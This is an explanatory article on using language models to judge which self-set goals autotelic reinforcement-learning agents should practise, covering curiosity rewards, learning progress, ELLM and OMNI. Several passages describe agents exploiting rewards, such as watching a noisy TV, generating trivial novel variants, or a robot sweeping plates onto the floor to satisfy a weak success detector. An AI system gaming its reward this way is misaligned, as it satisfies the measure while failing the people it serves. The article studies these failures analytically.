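# Using language models to judge which self-generated goals are interesting

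## Why agents that set their own goals need a filter

An autotelic agent is a program or robot that generates its own goals and learns to achieve them. Researchers hope such agents will keep acquiring skills for as long as they run, without an engineer writing out each new task. But most of the goals an agent could set itself would waste its time. Since 2023, several groups have tried filtering goals by asking a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, here mostly human-written text) which ones people would find worth pursuing. Examples include ELLM and OMNI, both from 2023, and OMNI-EPIC, from 2024.

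Suppose a household robot's owners let it practise while they are out, and it may set itself any task it can describe in a sentence. It could choose "load the dishwasher", but also "put the left shoe in the fridge" or "turn every mug so that its handle points north". Something has to decide which of these tasks it practises.

### Rewards from outside and from inside

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, its surroundings change, and a reward function returns a number. Training then adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase reward over time. Usually an engineer writes the reward function, which might give one point for each clean plate. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) argued that nobody can hand-craft a detailed reward for every environment. They instead studied intrinsic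 reward, which the learning system gives itself.

Burda and colleagues trained agents using a form of curiosity as the intrinsic reward. The agent carries a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the squared error of that prediction. A robot trained this way earns reward for opening an unfamiliar cupboard and less each time it opens the same one again. They tested this reward alone, without the game score, in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. One version still collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Their explanation is that game designers lay out levels so that exploring them leads the player onward. An agent looking for surprises therefore often scores points in these games, but a kitchen isn't laid out to guide a robot's exploration in this way.

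Curiosity of this kind involves no goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, separate rewards for knowledge, such as prediction error, from rewards for competence, which an agent earns by achieving goals it set itself. Autotelic agents learn from competence rewards. The paper defines a goal as a compact description paired with a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. For the robot, that might be the sentence "the mugs are on the shelf" and a test of whether they are. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, picks a goal, acts, stores what happened, computes its reward from the goal's achievement function and updates its policy. It can also update how it picks goals.

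Most of the agents in their survey chose goals from a set that an engineer had limited beforehand, such as positions in a maze or places for a block within the gripper's reach. Language removes that limit. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) recommends language for self-set goals because sentences are abstract and combine freely, so an agent can join goals it knows into new ones. This makes the household robot attractive, but it also causes the trouble. No agent has time to try every goal, and, as Colas and colleagues observe, a large goal space includes goals that are trivial, goals that are impossible, goals the agent sometimes reaches by luck without getting better at them, and goals it can reach only after mastering others.

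### Novelty, noise and Goodhart's law

The obvious first filter is novelty, which means practising whatever the agent has not done before. Prediction error is one way to measure novelty, but it fails when outcomes are random. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists several causes of a large prediction error. The agent may have seen few similar examples, which is the case where more exploration helps. But the outcome may also be random, the agent may lack information it needs, or the training of its predictor may have gone badly. The size of the error alone does not distinguish these causes. In the "noisy TV" thought experiment, an agent rewarded for prediction errors settles in front of a television showing static. A household robot could likewise toss a coin all afternoon and keep earning reward, because with random outcomes even a perfect predictor earns, on average, the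 entropy of the outcome (a measure of how unpredictable it is).

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last one. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found it, while agents with added curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

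One patch is to have the agent predict only the features of a scene that it can influence, which excludes ordinary TV static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fails once the agent holds the remote control, because the agent then influences the noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which proposes a reward for improvement in prediction, still tests for this problem. It uses a grid world in which half the cells show a new random pattern at every visit, so training cannot reduce the prediction error there below a fixed level.

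Novelty also fails when nothing is random. Suppose the robot keeps a task archive, a record of what it has already done, and counts any goal not in the archive as novel. It stacks the plates by size, then again with the blue one on top, then with the blue one second. Each stack counts as novel. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a standard way of exploiting a novelty measure: the agent produces many trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. The paper treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, quoting Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Distance from past behaviour is a fair sign that an agent is making progress as long as nobody optimises for it. Once the agent is rewarded for distance, it finds the easiest way to produce it, and distance no longer indicates much about progress.

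### What learning progress leaves in

A better filter looks at whether practice pays. The first remedy for the noisy TV was to reward prediction errors that shrink over time, since errors about static do not shrink. Colas and colleagues date the idea to the 1990s, and note that from 2007 researchers applied it to competence as well: the agent tracks its success rate in different parts of the goal space and practises where that rate is changing. This is learning progress. (The formulas vary between systems.)

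Learning progress filters out most of the bad goals on the list. The robot can already switch on a lamp, so its success rate stays at the top and there is no progress to find. It cannot rewire the house, so that rate stays at zero. When it guesses coin tosses, it succeeds half the time, and a filter that selected goals of middling difficulty would keep this goal. A filter based on learning progress rejects it, because the outcome is chance and practice never changes the success rate. If agents count falling success as well as rising success, they also go back to skills that they are forgetting.

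A filter based on learning progress cannot remove goals that are learnable but pointless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. The agent starts out clumsy at each arrangement and improves, so the filter lets each one through. Sometimes practice on earlier arrangements must make the agent good at a new one straight away, which leaves no progress to measure, and the filter drops it. But in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues found that training guided by learning progress alone was distracted by tasks such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood. They had planted those tasks as distractors, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks are elsewhere, but it does show that the filter fails to remove them. A better statistic probably wouldn't help much, because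 learning progress is calculated from the agent's own record of successes and failures, which contains no information about whether a skill was worth having.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a similar theoretical point in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, using an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for any fixed t, each artifact after t is eventually followed by one with a larger expected error. It is learnable if, for any fixed T, the expected error falls as t grows. An open-ended system must be both. Television static is not novel, because nothing new arrives once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. A television that keeps switching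 to arbitrary channels is novel but not learnable, because past channels do not help the observer predict the next one.

So far, this makes the earlier ideas of novelty and learnability exact. What people find interesting enters through ℓ, which the observer chooses, and Hughes and colleagues state that different observers will find different things interesting. An observer who scores the position of every fork may have a lot to learn from watching the robot all afternoon, even if its owners, who want dinner, do not. To serve the owners, the filter needs information about people. For a long time, experimenters supplied this information by choosing by hand which objects and interactions counted.

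### Taking the judgment from human text

These systems get their judgment of what is interesting from a foundation model. Zhang and colleagues reason that people write constantly about what they find interesting or dull, so a model trained on that writing should already have absorbed the distinction. Nobody then has to define "interesting", which they compare to Justice Potter Stewart's line, "I know it when I see it". Such a model can also evaluate any goal that can be put into words. *OpenLife* (2026), which concerns self-maintaining agents outside the laboratory, treats this as the main advantage. It argues that a fixed numerical reward is unsuitable when there is no fixed objective, and that a language model can serve as an evaluator with an open vocabulary.

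Human writing contains a sense of what people find interesting, but it is an assumption that a language model's answers reflect it. For some time the field treated that assumption as fact. Hughes and colleagues, citing OMNI, state without qualification that foundation models capture human notions of interestingness. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) points out that nobody had checked this by comparing the goals that models choose with the goals that people choose. There is reason to expect them to differ, because people don't write about a representative sample of what they do, and a goal that is interesting to read about may not be good practice for a robot. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Science News in *Can we train AI to be creative?* that language models more or less average the internet and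 are "super normie". He added that this may be an advantage here, if the resulting goals are novel without being too novel.

Goodhart's law also applies to the language model used as a judge. Zhang and colleagues expect any model to show pathologies once something optimises against it. Training a task generator to produce whatever the model rates as interesting might make those ratings unreliable. To counter this, the researchers suggest continuing to correct the model with new human ratings.

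An experiment from October 2026 bears on whether a capable agent still needs a separate filter. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no task and no reward. The agents climbed hills, built towers, staged bowling matches and ran small physics experiments. They also learned from these activities. Given an hour to get objects onto the island's highest point, they managed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island.

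One of the thirteen, however, drew a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions. It would review the list of what it had already built, pick a missing shape, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat, and lay it out in blocks. Cloos and colleagues interpret this as play because repetition with variation is one of the accepted signs of play in animals. It is also very close to the silverware problem, except that this agent kept a record of what it had made. The same agent never got onto a raised platform, but the researchers link this to a jumping technique it never wrote down rather than to the drawing. It would be a stretch to call these agents unfiltered, since a model trained on human text chose every activity and a start-up file described the agent as curious and easily bored, but any filter was in the same part of the agent that came up with the ideas.

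### Four places for a model, three questions about a goal

The proposer is one of four places where a language model can be used. As the proposer, the model reads a description of the house, and perhaps a list of what the robot can already do, and writes new goals. GPT-4 does this in one version of OMNI, set in a simulated kitchen. The damage from a weak proposer is hard to notice, because later steps can't recover the goals it fails to suggest.

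A model can instead select among existing goals. In OMNI's Crafter experiments, for example, the engineer supplies a thousand tasks and the model marks the interesting ones. The model can only choose from this list, which limits both how much it can help and how much harm it can do.

Vetting happens after a goal is proposed and before the agent trains on it. In OMNI-EPIC, according to Science News, one language model writes a new task and another decides whether it is interesting enough for the agent to train on. The second model only judges proposed tasks, so it can reject one like "point the mug handles north" but can't propose "load the dishwasher" instead.

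Finally, a model can score the attempt, either by looking at what the robot did or by writing the code that checks. This success detector serves as the achievement function, which is half of a goal as Colas and colleagues define it. If the detector for "clear the table" checks only that the camera sees no plates on the table, then sweeping them onto the floor counts as success, and the robot will learn to do that.

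Wherever the language model sits in the system, we can ask three separate questions about a goal: can the agent learn it now, is it interesting, and is it acceptable? A goal can meet any two of these criteria and fail the third. Rearranging the silverware is learnable and harmless but dull. Cooking a five-course dinner is interesting and welcome but far too hard for a robot that cannot yet cut a carrot. Picking the lock on the neighbours' door might be learnable and, as a feat of manipulation, very interesting, but it is not acceptable. Zhang and colleagues set two criteria for tasks in OMNI: a task must be learnable, and it must be interesting, which roughly means worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel. ELLM and OMNI-EPIC also address these two questions but were not designed to judge whether a goal is acceptable.

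## ELLM: rewarding an agent for goals a language model suggests

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduces ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), which uses a language model to propose goals and has no separate judge. The agent receives reward only for doing something the model has just suggested. A silverware arrangement that the model never mentions earns no reward, however new it is and however quickly the agent learns it. The model therefore also filters goals, in effect rejecting any it doesn't suggest.

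Du and colleagues wanted the suggested goals to be varied, possible in the agent's current situation, and likely to be ones people care about. By these standards, chopping a tree is a better goal than drinking a tree, and drinking water is better than walking into lava. They hoped a language model would already favour the better goal in each pair.

### How a suggestion becomes a reward

ELLM gives the language model a text description of the agent's situation. In Crafter, a program turns the game's internal state into a description such as "You see water, grass, cow, and diamond", followed by what the agent is facing, what it is carrying and whether it is hungry or hurt. Du and colleagues put this description into a prompt, together with a list of permitted verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, then generates a short list of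 goals. After the agent acts, another program describes the action with a verb and usually a noun, such as "chop tree".

The reward depends on how closely this description matches one of the suggestions. SentenceBERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), processes both. Let c be the description of what the agent just did, let g₁ to gₖ be the current suggestions, and let E(x) be the vector for the text x. The best match is

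Δmax = the largest value of cos(E(c), E(gᵢ)) over all i from 1 to k,

and the reward is

r = Δmax if Δmax > T, and r = 0 otherwise.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so sentences with similar meanings should score close to 1. The experimenters choose the threshold T. Because the formula takes the largest value, the agent only has to match one suggestion.

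ELLM also stops the agent from earning repeated rewards for the same goal. Before computing the reward, it removes any suggestion that the agent has already achieved in the current episode (one run of the game). The record of achieved suggestions is a task archive that is emptied at the start of each episode. When Du and colleagues switched this rule off, agents learned to repeat a few easy goals and explored little else.

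Suppose the agent is facing a tree, with a cow and some grass nearby, and Codex suggests "chop tree" and "attack cow". The threshold is 0.9, and the similarity scores here are invented. The agent first chops the grass. "Chop grass" scores 0.7 against "chop tree" and 0.3 against "attack cow", so the best match is below the threshold and the reward is 0. Next the agent chops the tree, which scores 1.0 and earns a reward of 1.0. ELLM then removes "chop tree" from the suggestions until the episode ends. If the agent chops a second tree, the best remaining match is "attack cow" at 0.3, and the reward is 0.

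With a threshold of 0.5, chopping the grass would have earned 0.7 while the tree was still standing. Chopping grass does have a use in Crafter, though, because it can yield a sapling to plant. It earned nothing in the example because Codex did not suggest it at that moment.

### Results in Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a game with 22 achievements, from simple ones such as drinking water up to mining a diamond. The original game has 17 actions, including an all-purpose "do" that means "attack" in front of a zombie and "eat" in front of a plant. Du and colleagues replaced these with 260 actions, most of them verb-noun pairs, so the agent could also try to drink a furnace or attack water. This makes exploration harder, and it suits ELLM's strengths because there are many more nonsensical actions to filter out. Du and colleagues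 also made the game easier for every method by increasing the damage the agent did to enemies and reducing the wood needed for a crafting table. Without these two changes, the methods still ranked in the same order over three runs.

Du and colleagues trained agents without the game's own reward, with five runs per method, and counted the different achievements each agent unlocked per episode. ELLM averaged about six. An oracle that rewarded only goals from a list of sensible ones reached about nine. Three methods that rewarded novelty all stayed below three. Random network distillation rewards prediction error, and APT rewards the agent for reaching states unlike others in its memory. The third method, which is the most informative comparison, rewarded the agent once per episode for any goal the 260 actions could express, including "drink tree". ELLM had the same rule against repetition,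 so its advantage over this method probably came from the choice of goals.

Du and colleagues tested whether this practice was useful for seven later tasks, including placing a crafting table, making a wooden sword and mining stone. Continuing to train the same agents on the new tasks worked badly for every method, and the agents often forgot even how to move around. The researchers instead trained a new agent for each task and let the old one choose half of its exploratory actions. With this help, ELLM was the only method with a success rate above zero on all seven tasks.

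Those results varied widely across tasks and runs. Mining stone was so difficult that the researchers had to add rewards for the steps leading up to it. The version of ELLM with the best average also received the sequence of subgoals for each task, which is a considerable hint. The version without the hint still had some success on every task.

### Results in Housekeep

The second test used *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), a simulator in which a robot, much like the one in the previous section, tidies a house without being told where things belong. Du and colleagues used four one-room scenes, each with five misplaced objects. The robot had to move, turn, look, pick up and put down, so it could not store a vase in a single action, as it might in Crafter.

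They also had a language model select goals from a list instead of suggesting its own. They used a program to list every combination of an object and a place, then asked text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, whether the object should go there. A placement became a goal if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no".

The language model was better at rejecting wrong placements than at accepting right ones. Depending on the scene, it rejected 87.6% to 94.0% of the wrong placements but accepted only 50% to 87.5% of the right ones. Each scene has few right placements, so each mistaken rejection matters a lot. ELLM agents tidied most successfully during pretraining in the two scenes where the model recognised right placements best. Over five runs per method, ELLM did better than the novelty-based methods in three of the four scenes. After further training on the correct placements, ELLM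 matched or beat them.

### What the model suggested, and what the agent was paid for

Du and colleagues also sorted the Crafter suggestions from two prompts by quality. The main prompt's examples contain seven goals, while a later prompt has more instructions but only two example goals. The table below shows each category's share of all suggestions ("suggested") and of the goals that earned the agent reward ("rewarded").

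| Kind of goal | Example | Main prompt: suggested | Main prompt: rewarded | Two-goal prompt: suggested | Two-goal prompt: rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Against common sense | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in the game | place lava | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

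About two thirds of the suggestions were sensible and feasible under the main prompt, but the researchers classified almost a third of the rewarded goals as nonsense. This happened because ELLM detects success in Crafter by checking whether the agent tried the action in front of the right object, not whether the action had any effect. An agent can therefore earn a reward for trying to mine grass while facing grass.

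Under the two-goal prompt, more than half of the rewarded goals were nonsense, yet performance in pretraining held up. Du and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of suggestions is not closely related to success. This is probably because attempting a nonsensical goal in Crafter wastes only a step or two, and the rule against repetition limits its reward to once per episode. So many bad suggestions would not be acceptable for a robot that could break things by pursuing them.

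Missing goals were more harmful. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which an agent in Crafter needs to collect stone. The agent needs stone to build a furnace, and a furnace to make the iron pickaxe that mines diamonds. An agent might still make the wooden pickaxe by accident, but ELLM would not reward it. Du and colleagues warn that an omission like this can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill.

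The paper gives no figure for the share of suggestions that were novel. ELLM removes goals already achieved, but it does not check whether the remaining ones are new in any deeper sense. One indirect measure is how far the suggestions went beyond the examples in the main prompt. Codex suggested 51 different goals, of which 15 were good, and seven of those 15 were already in the examples. Agents actually received reward for ten good goals, six of which came from the examples. So a person had written down a large part of the useful list before training began. The two-goal prompt weakens this objection, since agents did about as well when the model had far fewer goals to copy. However, that prompt also told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft and to favour actions the agent had not yet achieved.

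### Who decided what was meaningful

Du and colleagues say that ELLM guides agents towards "human-meaningful and plausibly useful behaviors", but they did not ask people in either experiment whether the suggested goals were meaningful. In Crafter, their main measure was how many of Hafner's achievements an agent unlocked. Hafner describes these achievements as semantically meaningful, and they are sensible milestones for a survival game, but they reflect one designer's view of what is worth doing. For example, an agent that built an elaborate garden would gain nothing on this measure beyond its first plant.

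Housekeep more plausibly reflects human opinion. Kant and colleagues recruited 372 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them where each object would be in a tidy home and in an untidy one. They collected ten answers for each combination of object and room, and counted a placement as correct if more than half of the respondents agreed. About 90% of the data showed only "fair to moderate" agreement, even after the researchers dropped the two most discordant answers out of every ten. People disagreed most about items such as fruit, medicines and packaged food. Du and colleagues also found that some of the model's placements that were counted as errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table.

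These measures do not account for harm. The Mechanical Turk workers said where people keep medicines, but not whether a child could reach them. In the Crafter analysis, "place lava" counts as a bad suggestion because the game does not allow it, rather than because lava kills the player. "Attack cow" counts as a good goal and is also one of the seven later tasks. The main prompt restricts the model to valid actions and objects, and the two-goal prompt also tells it to avoid suggestions that are "not possible or not desirable", such as eating a skeleton. These instructions rule out absurd goals, but not harmful goals that make sense.

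Du and colleagues treat safety partly as a matter of common sense. Discussing an earlier system that used a language model to tell safe states from unsafe ones, they describe this as a subset of the sensible behaviour that ELLM should produce, but they don't test this idea. In their note on societal impact, they warn that language models carry harmful biases and stereotypes, and that ELLM would need more careful study before anyone used it in the real world. They propose screening the suggestions for harmful content, putting guidelines in the prompt, or restricting the model to yes-or-no questions about a carefully limited set of goals.

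### When the descriptions are wrong

ELLM also depends on accurate descriptions, and in the main experiments a simulator provided perfect ones. A real robot would have to produce them from camera images. To test the effect of this, Du and colleagues trained a model to describe what the agent had done, using 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. Because the model's wording varied more, they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

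The new descriptions missed 11% of achievements on average, including every case of chopping grass, because people had described the sapling the agent picked up and not the chopping. Rewards for things the agent had not done were a bigger problem, especially when two goals shared a word. An agent that chopped a tree was very likely to be rewarded for "chop grass" as well, as in the invented example above. Performance across three runs was lower but still relatively good. Even accurate descriptions can leave out details that a task depends on. One of the later tasks required the agent to put two plants in a row, and ELLM could not have taught this directly because its descriptions could not express a row.

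Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, are more critical of rewards based on similarity. They report that in unmodified Crafter, ELLM's agent did no better than agents trained only to explore. They attribute its original success partly to its use of the game's internal state and to a smaller set of actions. The claim about actions is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which the number of actions grew from 17 to 260, but ELLM did depend on the game's internal state.

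In their own experiments, Huang and colleagues used a variant of ELLM with instructions written by experts, so they tested the similarity reward and not the language model's choice of goals. The similarity scores came from models that compare images or video with text. These scores stayed high when the researchers played the agent's behaviour backwards or put "do not" in front of the instruction. They also found that rewarding failures harmed learning more than overlooking successes did. This makes the success detector a weak point in ELLM even when every suggested goal is good.

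### What later work kept and changed

ELLM's prompt describes only the present moment, and Du and colleagues suggested adding the agent's past achievements to it. OMNI takes past successes into account when it selects tasks. Other systems, including LMA3 and SIMA 2, replaced the similarity score with a model's judgment of whether the agent succeeded.

Researchers also moved away from ELLM's original design because querying the language model was slow and expensive. ELLM asks for suggestions at every step, and Du and colleagues estimated that, without storing and reusing answers, a run of five million steps would spend 27 hours on queries and cost thousands of dollars. In *Words as Beacons*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024) still used a language model to propose goals, but had it plan an ordered series of subgoals at the start of each episode. To avoid querying it throughout training,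 they measured its typical errors beforehand and imitated them statistically. Their subgoals all serve a task that someone else has set, so the agent no longer chooses what to learn.

In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran ELLM with DeepSeek-V3, a much newer model, in a faster version of Crafter. To save time and money, they asked for goals only once every 200 steps, which put ELLM at a disadvantage because many suggestions would be out of date. ELLM scored 28.4% on a measure that combines the success rates for all 22 achievements, against 24.8% for a standard learning algorithm without a language model. Individual runs varied enough that this gap may be due to chance. Training was also about 150 times slower with ELLM. Qi and colleagues' own method scored 33.8%. It has a language model write a reusable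 program that generates goals, and it blocks actions irrelevant to the current goal.

In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026), the same group trained a small model that reads images and text to propose goals for this one game. Agents guided by the model scored 26.7% before this training and 34.9% after it, so general knowledge from pretraining helped only a little until the researchers added knowledge of the game. Programs written by two other language models, rather than people, set the preferred goals in the training data, which the paper calls "goal preferences". Most of the rejected alternatives are goals from the wrong moment in the game, or the right goals in the wrong order.

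## OMNI: asking a language model which tasks are interesting

ELLM rewarded an agent for doing what a language model had just suggested, so the agent might not learn a skill that the model never suggested. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses the language model only to adjust how often each task comes up in training. In the main experiments, an engineer supplies the complete list of tasks, a formula estimates which of them the agent is currently getting better at, and the model then marks some of them as boring. The agent earns its reward by completing whichever task it is working on.

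Zhang and colleagues published OMNI at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They call the language model a "model of interestingness". In their experiments, agents learned more with the filter than without it. How much the experiments show about human interest depends on what the researchers told the model.

### Measuring learning progress

At regular intervals during training, the system tests the agent on every task in the list. The first step is to correct each success rate for luck. If the agent succeeds at a rate of s, and an agent that acts at random succeeds at a rate of r, the corrected rate is

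p = (s − r) / (1 − r).

For guessing coin tosses, s and r are both 0.5, so p is 0. If the agent succeeds three times out of four at something that random actions achieve half the time, p is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues added this correction to a method that Ingmar Kanitscheider and colleagues had published in 2021. Without it, the agent spends too much of its early training on tasks that it often completes by luck. In a shorter Crafter experiment, with ten runs of 30 million steps for each version, agents learned more tasks with the correction than without it.

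The system then keeps two running averages for each task and updates both after every test:

recent = 0.1 × p + 0.9 × (the previous value of recent)

gradual = 0.1 × recent + 0.9 × (the previous value of gradual)

The second average trails behind the first, so the gap between them shows whether the agent's success rate has been changing. Before measuring the gap, the system passes both averages through a function that stretches the low end of the scale:

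f(p) = (1 − q)p / (p + q(1 − 2p)), with q = 0.1

learning progress = |f(recent) − f(gradual)|

The function leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but moves 0.1 up to 0.5, so the lowest tenth of the original scale fills half of the transformed scale. If a task's gradual average is 0.2 and its recent average is 0.3, f gives 0.692 and 0.794, and learning progress is about 0.10. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.9, f gives 0.973 and 0.988, and learning progress is only about 0.015. The same improvement counts almost seven times as much on the task that the agent usually fails. Zhang and colleagues want to favor tasks the agent usually fails because they are more likely to be new to it and give it few successes to learn from. The vertical bars in the formula mean that falling success counts as much as rising success.

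The averages keep the agent from chasing every lucky streak, but they also introduce a delay. If both start at zero and the agent suddenly begins to succeed at a task every time, learning progress is 0.42 after the first test and 0.47 after the second. It is still 0.15 after the tenth and 0.04 after the twentieth, although the agent has had nothing left to learn since the beginning.

### Marking tasks as boring

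Learning progress supplies each task's weight in the lottery that picks what the agent practises next. The language model's labels then change the weights. To get the labels, the system works through the task list as follows:

1. It takes the task with the highest success rate that has no label yet and puts it in the interesting set.
2. It gives the language model the interesting set, described as tasks that the player can already do well, and asks which of the unlabelled tasks are interesting.
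3. It puts the tasks that the model rejects in the boring set.
4. It repeats these steps until every task has a label.

In Crafter, "collect wood" might have the highest success rate, so it automatically joins the interesting set. The language model then rejects "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood". The next task without a label might be "place table", which also joins the set, and the model evaluates the remaining tasks again.

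The language model only removes tasks in this procedure, and any task it doesn't remove eventually joins the interesting set. The prompt may also describe the agent as good at tasks it has never completed, because it lists every task in the interesting set as mastered. This makes sense if the purpose is to avoid duplicates, since the procedure keeps one version of each task and discards any that the model judges too similar to it.

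Finally, the system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If there are 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, all with the same learning progress, this raises the interesting tasks' share of the training from 14% (15/105) to 99% (15/(15 + 0.09)).

A boring task keeps a small chance of selection, and this matters late in training. If the agent stops improving at the interesting tasks, their weights fall towards zero, and boring tasks on which it is still improving can take over the lottery. The household robot would go back to its silverware once it had run out of better things to learn. (One appendix to the paper adds a step that squeezes all the weights into the range between 0 and 1, which would leave even a task without any progress some weight. The paper's summary of the algorithm omits this step.)

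### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

For the Crafter experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed the need to find food or fight enemies. They kept the 15 achievements they considered unrelated to survival and defined these as the interesting tasks. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood" or "make 3 stone sword". Another 1,023 tasks stood for things far beyond the agent's ability, and the system recorded a failure whenever one came up. The language model was Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

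BabyAI is a grid world of small rooms containing coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. It has four kinds of instruction: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, and put one object next to another. A task is a sequence of up to five instructions, which gives 1,364 tasks. Here GPT-4 provided the labels.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing tasks: uniform sampling (every task is equally likely), learning progress alone, and OMNI. They ran each method ten times, for 100 million steps in Crafter and BabyAI and one million in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

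| Setting | Success rate that counts as learned | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 20% | 4 (4–6) | 55 (54–56) | 82 (80–87) |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 20% | 3 (2–3) | 9 (9–11) | 14 (14–14) |
| BabyAI | 20% | 1 (0–1) | 4 (4–6) | 8 (7–10) |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 60% | 0 (0–2) | 2 (0–3) | 13 (11–17) |

Uniform sampling was bound to do badly in Crafter because 91% of the tasks it drew were impossible, so comparing OMNI with learning progress alone is a better test of whether judging interest helps. In both Crafter and BabyAI, OMNI's agents learned more tasks at all four points in training that were compared, and the differences were statistically significant. On Crafter's interesting tasks, their average success rate was 78%, compared with 52% for learning progress alone.

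OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks than agents guided by learning progress alone. Of the 82 tasks they learned in Crafter, about 68 were numerical repeats, which the filter almost excluded from training. Agents guided by learning progress alone practised the repeats far more but learned only about 46 of them. This supports the researchers' view that the repeats weren't worth separate practice, since an agent that is good at finding iron can usually find a second piece. But it also means that these distractors were unusually safe to discard. If each boring task had required its own skill, the filter would have improved the agent's results on the interesting tasks but worsened them on the others, and the total number of tasks learned might have fallen.

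The benefit also depends on the number of boring tasks. With five instead of 90, sampling tasks uniformly at random would already devote 75% of training to the interesting ones, so even a perfect filter could add little. Zhang and colleagues argue that real environments contain endless trivial variations, which is plausible, but they chose the six-to-one ratio of boring to interesting tasks themselves.

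The gain in BabyAI was small. The number of tasks learned doubled from four to eight, but the average success rate over the whole list rose only from 0.59% to 0.75%, because most of the list consists of long sequences that no method learned. On tasks with one or two instructions, OMNI's average was close to 16%. Before giving GPT-4 the list, the researchers had removed many trivial variations by treating "go to a blue ball" and "go to a red key" as the same task.

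The confidence intervals describe differences between training runs, and they probably understate how much the language model's labels could vary. To save money, Zhang and colleagues stored the model's answers and reused them across runs, so runs that produced the same prompt received the same labels, including any mistakes.

### What the prompts teach the model

The Crafter prompt asks GPT-3 to imagine a player who wants to "learn as many different skills as possible", then gives three worked examples. In the first, the player can already collect wood. Collecting one, two or three pieces of wood is labelled "False", meaning boring, and the other twelve tasks, which include making two stone swords and placing three furnaces, are labelled "True". The second example does the same for a player who can make two iron pickaxes, and the third for one who can place three stones.

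That makes 45 labels, and the nine "False" ones all belong to repeats of the task that the player has mastered. A very short program could reproduce every label by ignoring the number in a task and rejecting the task if the rest matches something the player can do. So Zhang and colleagues defined numerical repeats as the boring tasks, and then showed GPT-3 examples in which repeats of a mastered task were labelled boring. GPT-3 still had to extend the pattern to larger numbers and longer lists, but it could do this without any sense of what people find interesting.

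The BabyAI prompt describes interest in more detail. It defines interesting tasks as "sufficiently different from the ones that it can already do", and adds that they should be novel, diverse and at least worth learning. GPT-4 has to explain its reasoning before it gives any labels. But the prompt also contains three worked examples, with explanations that make the rule explicit: recombinations of what the agent can already do are not interesting, while a task that introduces a new kind of action is. All 15 labels in the examples follow this rule.

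This rule is debatable, because one of the original arguments for describing goals in language was that an agent could combine goals it knew into new ones. For a household robot, "take out the plates, then set the table" is a useful recombination. BabyAI has only four kinds of instruction, so under this rule nothing is interesting once the agent has mastered all four. Zhang and colleagues accept that a more skilled agent would eventually need to move on to sequences, but their agents never became good enough for this to matter.

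The paper defines an interesting task as both worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel, but both sets of examples cover only novelty. None of them includes a task that is new but pointless. "Put the left shoe in the fridge", from the robot's list of possible goals, doesn't repeat anything the robot has done, so a model that followed the Crafter examples would mark it "True". GPT-3 or GPT-4 might well reject it anyway, but the experiments in Crafter and BabyAI didn't test this, because every boring task was a variation on a sensible one. In OMNI's prompts, including the one for the kitchen, the model is never asked what people would find interesting.

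### The comparison with an oracle

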